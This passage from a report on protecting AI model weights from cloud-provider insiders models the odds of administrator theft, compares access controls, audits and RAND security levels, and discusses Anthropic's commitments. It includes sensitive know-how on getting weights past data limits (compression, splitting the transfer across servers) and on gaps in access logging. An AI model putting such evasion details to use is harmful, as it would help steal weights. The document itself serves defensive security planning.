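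The "low" ratings for hosts without a login depend on the provider having built what it described, and NCC Group didn't test whether AWS had. The ratings for encrypted memory depend on the tenant keeping its keys away from the provider and refusing to release them to a machine that lacks security updates.

Second approval, by design, can't stop two administrators who work together. It still leaves much less risk than standing access, because a provider is much more likely to employ one dishonest administrator than two who find each other.

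Combining memory encryption with a host that has no login would protect the weights better than either measure alone. An insider could still push a malicious update through the release process, but the update would also have to get around the encryption.

### An illustrative probability model

Suppose a GPU cloud has 50 administrators who can reach a tenant's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of deciding to steal them. Both numbers are illustrative. The chance that at least one administrator decides to steal the weights in a given year is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, about once in 20 years. If all 50 have standing root access, that administrator can take the weights without anyone else's help.

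If every login needs a colleague's approval and honest approvers never make a mistake, a thief needs an accomplice. If administrators turn malicious independently of one another, the chance that at least two do so in the same year is 0.12%, or about once in 840 years.

Real approvers make mistakes. If an approver passes 30% of bad requests, a lone insider succeeds in about 1.5% of years, 12 times the risk from two administrators independently turning dishonest in the same year and colluding. A provider with these numbers should worry much more about careless approvals than about this kind of collusion.

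| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of theft in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any administrator can act alone | 1 − 0.999^50 | 4.9% |
| One approver passes 30% of bad requests | 4.9% × 0.3 | 1.5% |
| The same, but the insider can try three times | 4.9% × (1 − 0.7^3) | 3.2% |
| Two approvers each pass 30%, independently | 4.9% × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Approvers never err, and two administrators turn independently | 1 − 0.999^50 − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 | 0.12% |

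Repeated attempts undo much of the benefit of requiring a second person's approval. An insider whose request fails can wait for another fault and ask a different colleague, so a provider should investigate suspicious requests even after somebody refuses them. If a tenant approves some kinds of access in advance, as Oracle allows, every request of those kinds effectively passes and the risk goes back to 4.9%.

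Having fewer administrators reduces the risk under either rule. With five instead of 50, the chance that at least one turns malicious falls to 0.5%, and the chance that two do so independently falls to about 0.001%. This supports Schneier's view that the best defence is to limit the number of people an organisation has to trust.

In this model, a host without logins still carries some insider risk because engineers write its software. If there are 50 engineers, each with the same 0.1% chance of turning malicious, and two reviewers each miss 30% of disguised flaws, the risk is about 0.4% a year, the same as in the row for two approvers. However, one successful theft could affect many more tenants.

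### Why dishonest colleagues may come in pairs

The 0.12% figure depends on administrators turning malicious independently of one another. But people recruit their colleagues, and criminals who know that a theft requires two administrators will try to recruit both.

The lawsuit over the Coinbase theft alleges that one TaskUs employee and an accomplice recruited others, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs disputes this and says it found only two employees who stole data. Coinbase told regulators that the criminals seemed to have paid multiple workers. Weiss reports that TaskUs fired 226 people at the site, and the lawsuit says it did so because it couldn't tell who was involved. Even if TaskUs is right, two dishonest employees would be enough to defeat a two-person rule.

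If the model also assumes that one in ten dishonest administrators recruits a colleague, the chance of a dishonest pair rises from 0.12% to about 0.6% a year. If a criminal group succeeds in bribing two administrators in 1% of years, the total chance of a dishonest pair is at least 1% a year, even if nobody on the staff would have stolen anything unprompted. The team leaders in the lawsuit are a particular worry because a provider might well choose such people as approvers.

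An insider may not need a willing accomplice. Snowden tricked a colleague into giving up a password, and an administrator who did the same could approve their own request. Prosecutors said that another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. The employee may have thought of it as a small favour, and an approver could easily think the same about approving a friend's routine repair.

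Providers can make collusion harder by choosing approvers from a different team or country, ideally at random so that an insider can't know whom to bribe. But if those approvers understand the work less, they could be more likely to approve requests carelessly.

### How long it takes to copy the weights out

After getting access, a thief still has to move the weights somewhere else. One terabyte is about the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Sending it takes the following times, assuming the thief can use the whole connection:

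| Outbound speed | Time to send one terabyte |
| --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

At 100 gigabits per second, a thief would finish copying the weights before anyone could read an alert. Limiting outbound traffic gives staff time to respond, but it only delays the theft unless an alarm also alerts them.

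Limits on outbound data suit model weights because a server that answers questions in text sends out very little data. If it produces 50,000 tokens a second, at about four characters each, the text comes to 1.6 megabits per second. Web formats add a good deal, but the total would still be far below the speed of a modern server's network cards. Limits are harder to set for a model that produces video.

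*The NSA and Snowden* recommends monitoring how many documents each person opens and how quickly, and automatically cutting off anyone whose numbers are abnormal. For weights, the provider should also add up traffic over weeks, since a patient thief might stay just under the hourly limit. The limit also has to cover the whole cluster, because a thief who sent a different part of the model from each of 100 servers, at 10 megabits per second each, would again need only 2.2 hours to send all of it.

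Where a limit on outbound data is enforced matters as much as its size. An administrator with root access can switch off a limit set in the host's operating system. A limit in a separate network card or switch is safer, as long as the same administrator can't change its settings. Storage needs a limit too, because a thief with the right credentials could download the weights from there without accessing a GPU server.

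Limiting the speed of data transfers is harder during training, because a provider can't slow down the traffic between servers or the writing of checkpoints. It has to apply the limit at the edge of the cluster and its storage, and require approval for any copy to another system.

Ding's trick of converting documents to another format wouldn't get around a limit on data volume, which applies regardless of format. A thief could instead compress the weights. Storing each number in four bits rather than eight would halve the transfer time and might make the stolen model only slightly worse. Photographing a screen, which worked at Coinbase, would be far too slow. If each photograph captured 5,000 characters of one byte each, a terabyte would take 200 million photographs, or about 2,700 years at 200 a day.

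Snowden's use of a thumb drive to carry out data is the more serious precedent. One of the 3.84-terabyte drives in an NVIDIA B300 server could hold the entire terabyte of weights, and a technician who carried it out would not trigger a network alarm. *The NSA and Snowden* suggests disabling USB ports and scanning people with metal detectors as they leave. Data centre staff have legitimate reasons to carry failed drives, so the provider would need to keep a record of each one until someone destroys it.

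### The numbers that are missing

The model's most important input is the chance that an administrator turns against their employer, which can't be estimated reliably from the known cases. The NSA had about 1,000 administrators, so one Snowden in a single year would imply a rate of 0.1%. But choosing the NSA because Snowden worked there exaggerates the rate, while counting only insiders who were caught understates it, and neither error's size is known. Administrators who manage weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars may also receive much larger bribes than support staff at a cryptocurrency exchange.

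The 30% error rate for approvers and the one-in-ten chance of recruiting a colleague are also guesses. The real figures probably vary a lot between providers, and an error rate measured on routine approvals might not apply to a request an insider designs to look routine. The model also leaves out the chance that an alarm stops the transfer, which could affect the result more than any of the other numbers.

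A provider could measure some of this risk itself. It could send its approvers fake requests they should refuse, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and count how many they approve. It could also ask a security team to copy a dummy file the size of the weights out of the cluster, and time how long it takes anyone to notice.

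## What a tenant can verify about operator access

A provider can test its own approvers, but an AI company that rents the servers has to judge from outside whether the provider has described its staff's access truthfully. The company might have seven kinds of evidence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the tenant learns | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
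| Public statement | What the provider is willing to say about itself. | The statement may be out of date or leave out awkward details. |
| Contract term | The provider accepts legal liability if it breaks the term. | An employee may break the rules anyway. |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit | An outsider checked that the provider follows its own procedures. | Those procedures may give many people root. |
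| Government authorisation, such as FedRAMP | An assessor checked the provider against the government's rules. | The authorisation may not cover GPU servers, and staff may follow the rules badly. |
| Commissioned technical review | Security experts examined the design, as NCC Group did for AWS. | The real hosts may differ from the design. |
| Access log the tenant can read | When the provider's staff opened the tenant's data, and why. | The log may exclude some kinds of access. |
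| Attestation against published software | Which software a particular machine is running. | The software may contain a hidden flaw, or an attacker may have forged the report. |

The order isn't strict, because a precise contract term can be worth more than a vague audit. AWS promises that its staff have no technical means to read content on Nitro servers. That is a claim about how the machines work, which AWS's lawyers presumably checked with engineers. CoreWeave's promise not to access OpenAI's data is about conduct, and CoreWeave could keep that promise even if many of its employees were able to read the data. After a theft, a tenant could sue under either term, but the tenant would have to show that the provider was responsible, and cloud contracts usually cap damages.

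### What auditors check

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses how a company protects its customers' data. A Type I report covers whether the company's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The GPU rental company Spheron says the purpose is to check whether a company's security practices match what it claims on paper.

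The company writes much of that paper itself. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, contains the auditor's opinion, an assertion by METR's management and METR's description of its own system. The accounting profession's criteria set broad goals, such as limiting access to people who need it, and each company chooses controls to meet them.

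Suppose a GPU cloud's stated control is that only authorised operations staff have root and that managers review the list every quarter. For a Type II report, the auditor would pick some names from the list and check that a manager had approved each one. The auditor would also check that people who left the company lost their accounts and that the quarterly reviews took place. The provider would pass even if 50 people had permanent root all year, as long as the records were in order.

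An audit is also unlikely to uncover a theft. If the auditor examined 25 of 1,000 logins at random, the chance of picking the one in which an operator copied the weights would be 2.5%. Even if the auditor picked that login, it would probably have a convincing repair ticket attached.

Fluidstack, another GPU cloud, has both certificates and direct staff access. Its *Security built for high-stakes AI* lists SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, and says that Fluidstack's engineers maintain and monitor customers' clusters directly. It also mentions access controls and audit logs, which a SOC 2 auditor would look for.

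A tenant should therefore ask for the full report, which describes each control, how the auditor tested it and any failures. The most useful parts are the controls on root access and baseboard management controllers (BMCs), if there are any. The tenant should also check how long a period the audit covered. Vast.ai's first audit covered three months, after which the company moved to a 12-month cycle, according to *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification*.

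The audit report may also leave out other companies the provider depends on. Vast.ai is a marketplace for GPUs that sit in other companies' data centres, and its audit covers its own platform. In *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel say they would like to know more about who the underlying providers are, since customers generally see only a location. An operator at one of those data centres could have root access.

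ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate confirms that a company assesses its risks and has a system for dealing with them. But the company largely chooses its own controls, and it could decide that giving the operations team root access is an acceptable risk.

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, leaves less to the provider because the government sets the controls and the provider has to keep reporting after approval. But Microsoft's poorly qualified "digital escorts" worked on Defense Department systems for about nine years, even though the department's own approval process builds on FedRAMP. Approval also applies only to particular services, so a tenant has to check that it covers the GPU servers it rents.

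### What the ClusterMAX ratings cover

SemiAnalysis tests GPU clouds itself for its ClusterMAX ratings, which many buyers use to choose a provider. The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to only 19. The medalists include CoreWeave and Nebius (Platinum), Google and Oracle (Gold), Microsoft Azure and Lambda (Silver), and Crusoe (Bronze).

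ClusterMAX medals roughly indicate which providers hold certificates. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, which describes the previous editions, lists a missing SOC 2 or ISO 27001 attestation among the critical faults that can keep a provider below Bronze. CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe therefore probably all have at least one of the two. Some smaller companies are further behind, and Hyperstack has listed ISO 27001 as upcoming. A tenant worried about operators can learn little from comparing certificates, because a provider can get them without restricting root access.

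The medals don't measure staff access either. In the November 2025 edition, SemiAnalysis had four security criteria:

- audits such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001
- the compliance needed to serve customers worldwide
- separation between tenants on the internal network
- up-to-date drivers and firmware, with a process for fixing future flaws

None of these covers the provider's own operators. In that edition, AWS received only Silver, although nobody can log in to its Nitro hosts, while CoreWeave, whose staff can request root, received Platinum. That is reasonable for a rating that also covers price, speed and support, but a medal doesn't show whether a provider's staff can access its hosts. Also, ClusterMAX ranks managed clusters, whereas SemiAnalysis says the leading AI companies rent bare metal.

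SemiAnalysis's security tests are more informative than the medals. Between April and July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. On one cluster, the provider confirmed that its own key could log in to every server without a password. The key gave root access, and any insider or outsider who copied it could have had the same access. SemiAnalysis also found BMC networks that tenants could reach, and a monitoring key at one provider that could read measurements and logs from every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. It told the providers, and says it either verified the fixes or received written confirmation of them.

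A tenant with root on its own servers can do some of this testing too. It can look for accounts and keys that belong to the provider, remove them and check whether they return. It can't see who at the provider holds a key or who can use the BMC. SemiAnalysis interviews providers about parts of their systems that a customer can't test, so its assessment of those parts relies partly on what the providers say.

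Providers also have time to prepare for reviews. SemiAnalysis sent out its criteria before the 2025 tests, and says some providers were patching critical flaws they had just learned about from its outreach. A provider that knows it is being reviewed may hand over a cluster in better condition than the one it gives an ordinary customer.

SemiAnalysis has commercial interests in this industry because it sells research subscriptions, including a model of GPU cloud costs, and consulting. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that no part of what clients pay SemiAnalysis depends on the ratings. Top-rated providers also benefit, and CoreWeave markets its result in *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*. However, SemiAnalysis refused when one provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or reword a security finding.

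By June 2026 the ratings had 142 criteria, according to vCluster (2026), a software company that advertises its product as one of the security requirements. SemiAnalysis now also criticises providers whose employees can get privileged access to a tenant's logs and dashboards without permission. A future edition could extend this criticism to root and BMC access, which would make the ratings much more useful for protecting weights.

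### Google's record of staff access

Google's Access Transparency service gives customers direct evidence of individual employees' actions by logging when Google's staff access content that a customer has uploaded. The service became generally available in 2018 for six products, including server rental and storage, according to eWeek's *Google’s Cloud Access Transparency Logs Now Generally Available* (2018). Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval* says the log entries arrive in near real time. The Access Approval service asks for the customer's consent before staff access the content, except during an outage.

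Tenants can also send the entries to their own security software, as Google Cloud suggests. They can then raise an alarm if an entry doesn't match a support ticket they opened, and they have a copy that an insider at Google can't delete.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five cases in which the service makes no entry:

- The law forbids Google from telling the customer.
- The customer's own permission settings gave the employee access. A different log records this, if the customer has turned it on.
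- The access doesn't target customer data, as when an employee works out the average size of records in a database that many customers share.
- The content is only a public name or identifier, such as the name of a virtual machine.
- One of Google's standard automated systems gets the data, using code that has passed a security and privacy review by more than one person.

The third and fifth exceptions matter most for model weights. The third could leave host repairs unrecorded, a gap similar to the one in Microsoft's Customer Lockbox. Under the fifth, a malicious update that passed review could copy the weights without creating an entry.

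Log coverage also varies between products. Google Cloud's *Supported services* says that staff access to data in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for building and running AI systems, "isn't always logged". An AI company that keeps weights there would have weaker evidence about staff access than one that keeps them in a fully covered service.

An empty log could mean that nobody looked at the weights or that somebody looked in a way the service doesn't record. A tenant can partly check this by opening a support case that requires Google's staff to examine a dummy file, then seeing whether an entry appears. An entry would confirm that the log records access by honest employees, but a dishonest one might know how to avoid being logged.

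### Public logs of software releases

If a provider published all its host software, outsiders could look for hidden ways to reach tenants' data. Apple does something like this for Private Cloud Compute. It publishes the software its servers run, and an Apple device sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches a published release. A GPU cloud could adapt this idea.

1. The provider publishes each release of its host software and adds the release's fingerprint to a public log.
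2. Each host produces an attestation containing the fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. The tenant's key service looks for that fingerprint in the log, and releases the key to the weights only if it finds it.
4. Security researchers download the releases and examine them.

The provider must not be able to edit the log without being detected. The usual method arranges the entries in a tree, combining their fingerprints in pairs until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final fingerprint. Each extra layer of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so proving that a release is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 fingerprints (2^20 is roughly a million). Tenants should compare the final fingerprint with one another, in case the provider shows different logs to different customers.

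An insider who wanted to release malicious software would then have to publish it, where anyone could find it years later. This is a strong deterrent, though reviewers might still miss a disguised flaw. The log also depends on genuine attestations, and the physical attacks of 2025 showed that an attacker can forge them. Outsiders could check that every host runs the same manufacturers' firmware, but they could not easily tell what the firmware does without its source code.

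### Terms a large tenant could demand

Leading AI companies generally limit a GPU cloud's operators to read-only access to their systems, according to SemiAnalysis. This helps prevent sabotage, but how well it prevents theft depends on what the operators can read. Temperature readings and error counts are harmless, but an operator who can read every file on a host can copy the weights without changing anything.

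Most of these companies' contracts are private, but NVIDIA rents GPU servers from other clouds and publishes its requirements for them. The September 2026 version (NVIDIA, 2026) and the agreements and services described earlier give public examples of several terms a tenant could ask for.

| Term | Closest public example |
| --- | --- |
| Only named staff may work on the tenant's hosts | NVIDIA says exported logs should identify who acted, though this doesn't limit who may act. |
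| The tenant approves each login | CoreWeave offers this on request, and Oracle offers it for some products. |
| The tenant can withdraw staff access | Lambda allows this at any time under its managed model. |
| The provider restricts the BMC | NVIDIA requires a separate network that staff can enter only through a specially secured server. |
| The tenant receives the logs | NVIDIA requires a way to export them. |
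| The tenant may test the provider's security | OpenAI has this right in its contract with CoreWeave. |

NVIDIA wants exported log records to include the person, the time, the action and whether the system allowed it. It also requires 99.95% of measurements and operational logs, including the BMCs' event logs, to be available within two minutes, but CoreWeave can take a day to supply the commands an employee typed. In an earlier version of the requirements, *Security and Identity Management* (2026), NVIDIA told providers to keep audit logs for 30 days but didn't require an export. Thirty days is too short to investigate a theft that nobody notices for months, so being able to keep a copy is an improvement.

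NVIDIA's other requirements are looser. It accepts a SOC 2 Type I report, which doesn't cover whether controls worked over time. Where it has no clear way to test a requirement, providers grade themselves and NVIDIA reviews the result. Its BMC rule controls how staff reach the BMCs but not how many people may do so. An AI company with valuable weights should ask for more, such as the right to approve each temporary BMC password before the provider's software issues it.

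A small AI company may struggle to get any of this. Nanos and colleagues describe a market with almost no spare GPUs, in which Nebius can charge young AI companies "seller's prices". But NVIDIA says it expects providers to offer all their customers the services it requires, so a smaller tenant of such a provider could ask for the same log export without negotiating a special contract.

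## How the arrangements compare with proposed security levels for model weights

NVIDIA's requirements are one large customer's terms for the clouds it rents from. RAND's 2024 report proposes a more general scale of five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. RAND wrote the scale for AI companies as a rough guide, not a formal standard, so applying it to a cloud provider's operators takes some interpretation.

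### Five kinds of attacker

RAND defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million, or an insider with less money but real access |
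| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system that has only reached SL2. It puts them in the same class as criminal groups because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

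RAND's example of an insider is a senior researcher at the AI company. A cloud provider's operators work for a different company, but SL3 covers them through its rules on suppliers. A supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the AI company itself.

Above SL3, the insider may be working for a government. RAND's experts estimated that at a technology company with only basic security, a single bribery attempt would have a 60–80% chance of helping the most capable criminal groups or ordinary state operations get closer to the weights. For a state's top-priority operations, they put the chance above 80%. Planting a job candidate would have at most a 20% chance of helping criminals, but again a more than 80% chance of helping a top-priority state operation. These are rough averages, and the experts disagreed more about bribery and planted candidates than about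 ordinary hacking.

RAND also points out that a recruiter can lie about who they are. An operator who would never help a foreign government might help someone posing as a campaigner for more openness about AI.

### What each level requires

These are RAND's main measures on access to the weights, listed under the level where each first appears. Every level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

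| Subject | SL1 and SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator access | Only staff who need access have it, and the system logs what they do. | Nobody has permanent access, and no outside service has any. Staff use interfaces that make copying hard. | Third parties may never enter the protected area or access the weights. | Nobody works on the system alone or bypasses security to fix an outage. |
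| Approval by several people | No requirement. | Two people approve sensitive code. Several, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. | Changes to code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that others can block them. | Several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network. |
| Isolation | Weights stay on servers, not laptops. | The machines holding weights serve no other organisation. | The machines have at least their own room, and hardware limits how much data can leave. | Weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside special tamperproof devices. |
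| Confidential computing | No requirement. | No requirement. | Required when available, with protection against physical attacks. | The special devices can run the model but can't output its weights. |
| Physical access | Guards admit only authorised people. | Visitors pass two locked doors or checkpoints, and staff search for intruders and hidden devices. | Even two people together need further approval to enter. Phones and USB sticks stay outside. | Armed guards protect the area, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week. |

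SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. A GPU cloud where 50 operators have unrestricted root would have more than twice that many, not counting the tenant's own staff.

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 could be hard to meet. RAND's example is 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, enough for about 400 tokens of text a second. A busy server producing 50,000 tokens a second would produce more than 100 times that. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued about whether such limits could work without severely harming legitimate use.

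A looser limit would still help. If the hardware allowed just enough traffic for those 50,000 tokens a second, a thief using all of it would need about 58 days to send the full terabyte. But RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the whole, because a thief could compress the weights or steal only some of them. On that assumption, the theft would take about six days.

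### How the four arrangements measure up

The table applies some of these requirements to the provider's staff. AWS's Nitro hosts are the example of a design with no operator login, and Google's controls are the example of second approval. "Unclear" means public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Requirement | No operator login | Second person's approval | Standing root and BMC access | Encrypted memory, staff keep root |
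| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permanent access to weights (SL3) | Meets it | Meets it if all access is temporary | Fails | Meets it if the tenant controls the keys |
| Interfaces that make copying hard (SL3) | Meets it | Meets it with narrow commands, fails with a root shell | Fails | Meets it where no known attack works |
| Two people approve sensitive code, with no way around them (SL3) | Meets it, by AWS's account | Unclear, because Google's check has an emergency override and may not cover rented hosts | Unclear | Depends on the tenant, whose code handles the weights |
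| Confidential computing that resists physical attacks (SL4) | Removing logins doesn't provide it | Approval rules don't provide it | Fails | Fails on physical attacks |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data (SL4) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| No bypassing security during an outage (SL5) | Meets it on the host | Fails | Fails | Depends on the tenant's key service |

For SL3, RAND asks for temporary access and approval by more than one person, and Google's approach appears to provide both. RAND also says that even authorised people should not be able to read the weights directly, since anyone who can read them can copy them. An approved root shell on a host with unencrypted weights therefore falls short of SL3, however careful the approver is. CoreWeave staff can also request root for a limited time, and that access falls short for the same reason if the weights on the host are unencrypted.

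Lambda's physical-only service might do better than either, because Lambda promises to keep no access after handover. That would depend on who holds the passwords for the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and on the tenant building restricted interfaces for its own staff.

If AWS built its hosts as it says, they do best on administrator access, but renting them isn't enough for SL3. RAND says a company keeping weights in a cloud should use a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud (a separate part of AWS for government work), "not standard AWS". At SL4, RAND calls for every outside connection to pass through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Nitro Cards wouldn't qualify because they run software that AWS regularly updates.

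Encrypted memory comes closest to RAND's requirement for confidential computing, but RAND also requires the protected environment to create and keep the key to the weights, run only audited, signed code, and output only the model's answers. A separate service usually holds the key, so a tenant would have to run that service inside protected hardware too. Current processors also don't resist physical attacks as SL4 requires, as the $159 device that defeated Intel's protection in 2026 showed.

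### Why removing logins doesn't earn a level

A security level covers every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach them. A speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, said that AI researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that did this would fail SL2 even if none of its rented servers had an operator login, because a thief could steal a laptop instead.

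The levels also include requirements unrelated to hosts. At SL3, the AI company needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of its workforce, whichever is larger. For a start-up with 50 employees, that would be almost half the company. SL4 calls for about 100 security staff.

Another obstacle is the number of independent security layers RAND requires, which is two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should protect the weights even if all the others fail. Removing logins could count as one layer, and encrypted memory might provide a second against remote operators. The two are less independent against a technician at the rack, because the known interposer attacks on encrypted memory need control of the host as well as physical access.

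Protecting the weights does not protect an AI company's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the methods that AI companies use to improve their models. It lists 44 ways to steal these methods and notes that a short conversation can reveal some of the methods. No restriction on cloud operators would stop an AI company's own researcher from disclosing a method this way.

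### What the SL5 Task Force would require

The most detailed attempt to turn RAND's top security level into rules is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include security chiefs at OpenAI and Fluidstack and several Anthropic employees, who don't necessarily endorse all of it.

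The draft would put the most important models in "weight enclaves", groups of machines on a network with no connection to the outside world. It combines three of the approaches that cloud providers have mostly adopted separately:

- Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and interactive coding environments are forbidden. This would rule out an ordinary root shell.
- Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people. At least one must have the highest of five clearance levels.
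- The GPU must be able to refuse the host access to its memory, even if an attacker has full control of the host.

Existing GPUs don't fully meet the last of these. Thiergart and colleagues say NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on protections in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. They want the GPU to do this itself, so that a flaw in the processor wouldn't expose the weights.

Even a GPU that runs only approved code could leak the weights. An attacker who controlled the host might run individually harmless operations in an order that sent the weights out. The draft suggests having the GPU's firmware check the order, or joining operations into larger blocks that engineers verify in advance. It leaves open whether either method would work for training and other normal uses.

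The rules would apply directly to a cloud provider's staff. Every building on the network has to comply, including data centres away from the AI company's offices, and suppliers must hold their subcontractors to the security terms in their own contracts. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Someone with that clearance would have to escort a manufacturer's visiting engineers throughout their visit.

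This would make repairs slower but probably not unaffordable. At the rate of hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 interruptions a day. If each needed an hour's visit by two people, the visits would take 74 person-hours a day, or about nine eight-hour shifts. Finding enough people who could pass the vetting might be harder than paying them. The draft's rule also covers the escort's clearance but not their technical knowledge, which Microsoft's digital escorts often lacked.

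Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents, and say governments may have to help. They also ask whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they have in mind. Their current draft would let an AI company's own security chief certify its buildings, though they question how much assurance that would give.

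The US government has also started work on standards. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson at NIST was open for public comment until 25 September 2026. It responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Wiley describes the draft's recommendations as basic, so an AI company that wants to stop a state-backed insider will probably need stricter rules.

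### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. One set of these safeguards, the ASL-3 Security Standard, has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but commits Anthropic to narrower protection against insiders.

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for meeting the standard. The company intended to remove permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. Employees would instead get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, and would need a hardware security key, a reason and someone's approval. These controls are close to RAND's SL3 measures on administrator access.

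Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025. Its scope had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all insiders compromised by a state, along with "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

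The change, which Anthropic called minor, removed from the standard's scope the insiders with the best opportunity to steal weights. Anthropic's access controls may still stop many of them, but the standard does not require this. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders who already have significant access, and the Foundation for American Innovation counts sophisticated insiders among the threats to AI data centres.

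The standard is less clear about a cloud provider's staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 blog post, argues that an AI company's weights can be no safer than the cloud provider that hosts them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams. The post says this should include teams at the companies that host its weights, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded with a note on the post.

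Much of the disagreement is about who counts as an "insider". If the term includes a cloud provider's employees, the standard does not cover operators who can get root access to hosts holding Anthropic's weights. If it means only Anthropic's own employees and contractors, as the post argues, those operators are outsiders whom the standard may require Anthropic to stop. Whether Anthropic meets its standard would then depend partly on how its cloud providers control their staff. A clear definition would also help the many other AI companies that rent servers.

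Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and now publishes safety goals and reports on the risks of its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that Anthropic had hoped to work with governments on safeguards that one company would struggle to achieve alone, and that only parts of its original plan had worked out. Anthropic's public summaries of the new version and of three updates up to May 2026 mention no change to how the policy treats insiders or cloud providers' staff.

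### Whether rented hardware can reach SL4 or SL5

In 2024, RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet SL4, but thought a more specialised service might. The tenant's machines would need at least their own room, and RAND says that third parties must never enter the protected area. A strict reading of that rule would exclude the provider's own technicians. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, under which CoreWeave's technicians repair the servers, would then not meet SL4, even though OpenAI controls the software.

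Thiergart and colleagues are more flexible on this point, although they are writing about a higher security level. They would let outside engineers in with an escort, and would let a provider's technicians work there if they passed the same vetting as the AI company's staff. This seems more realistic for rented hardware, since somebody has to replace broken parts.

RAND's experts disagreed much more about the top levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others said no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were the most controversial.

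RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because an AI company has to keep its models online for customers. RAND proposed tamperproof devices that would run a model without releasing its weights, but it knew of no working version.

The SL5 Task Force partly avoids this problem by focusing on models that an AI company uses for its own research, which don't need an internet connection. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of a decision to do so. It has started with buildings and chips because they take years to prepare. A GPU maker, for example, has to include the security features before it finalises a chip's design.

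Nevo, the lead author on RAND's report, also thinks the goal is achievable, but as a national project. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, proposes that US security agencies teach AI companies and hyperscalers how to check their software for weaknesses, which would also help protect the release process from insiders.

A provider could therefore plausibly offer SL4, and perhaps eventually SL5, by renting out a whole building with vetted technicians, no root logins and no outside network connection. That would suit an AI company's internal research much better than a public chatbot, and would be a very different product from the servers that GPU clouds rent out today.
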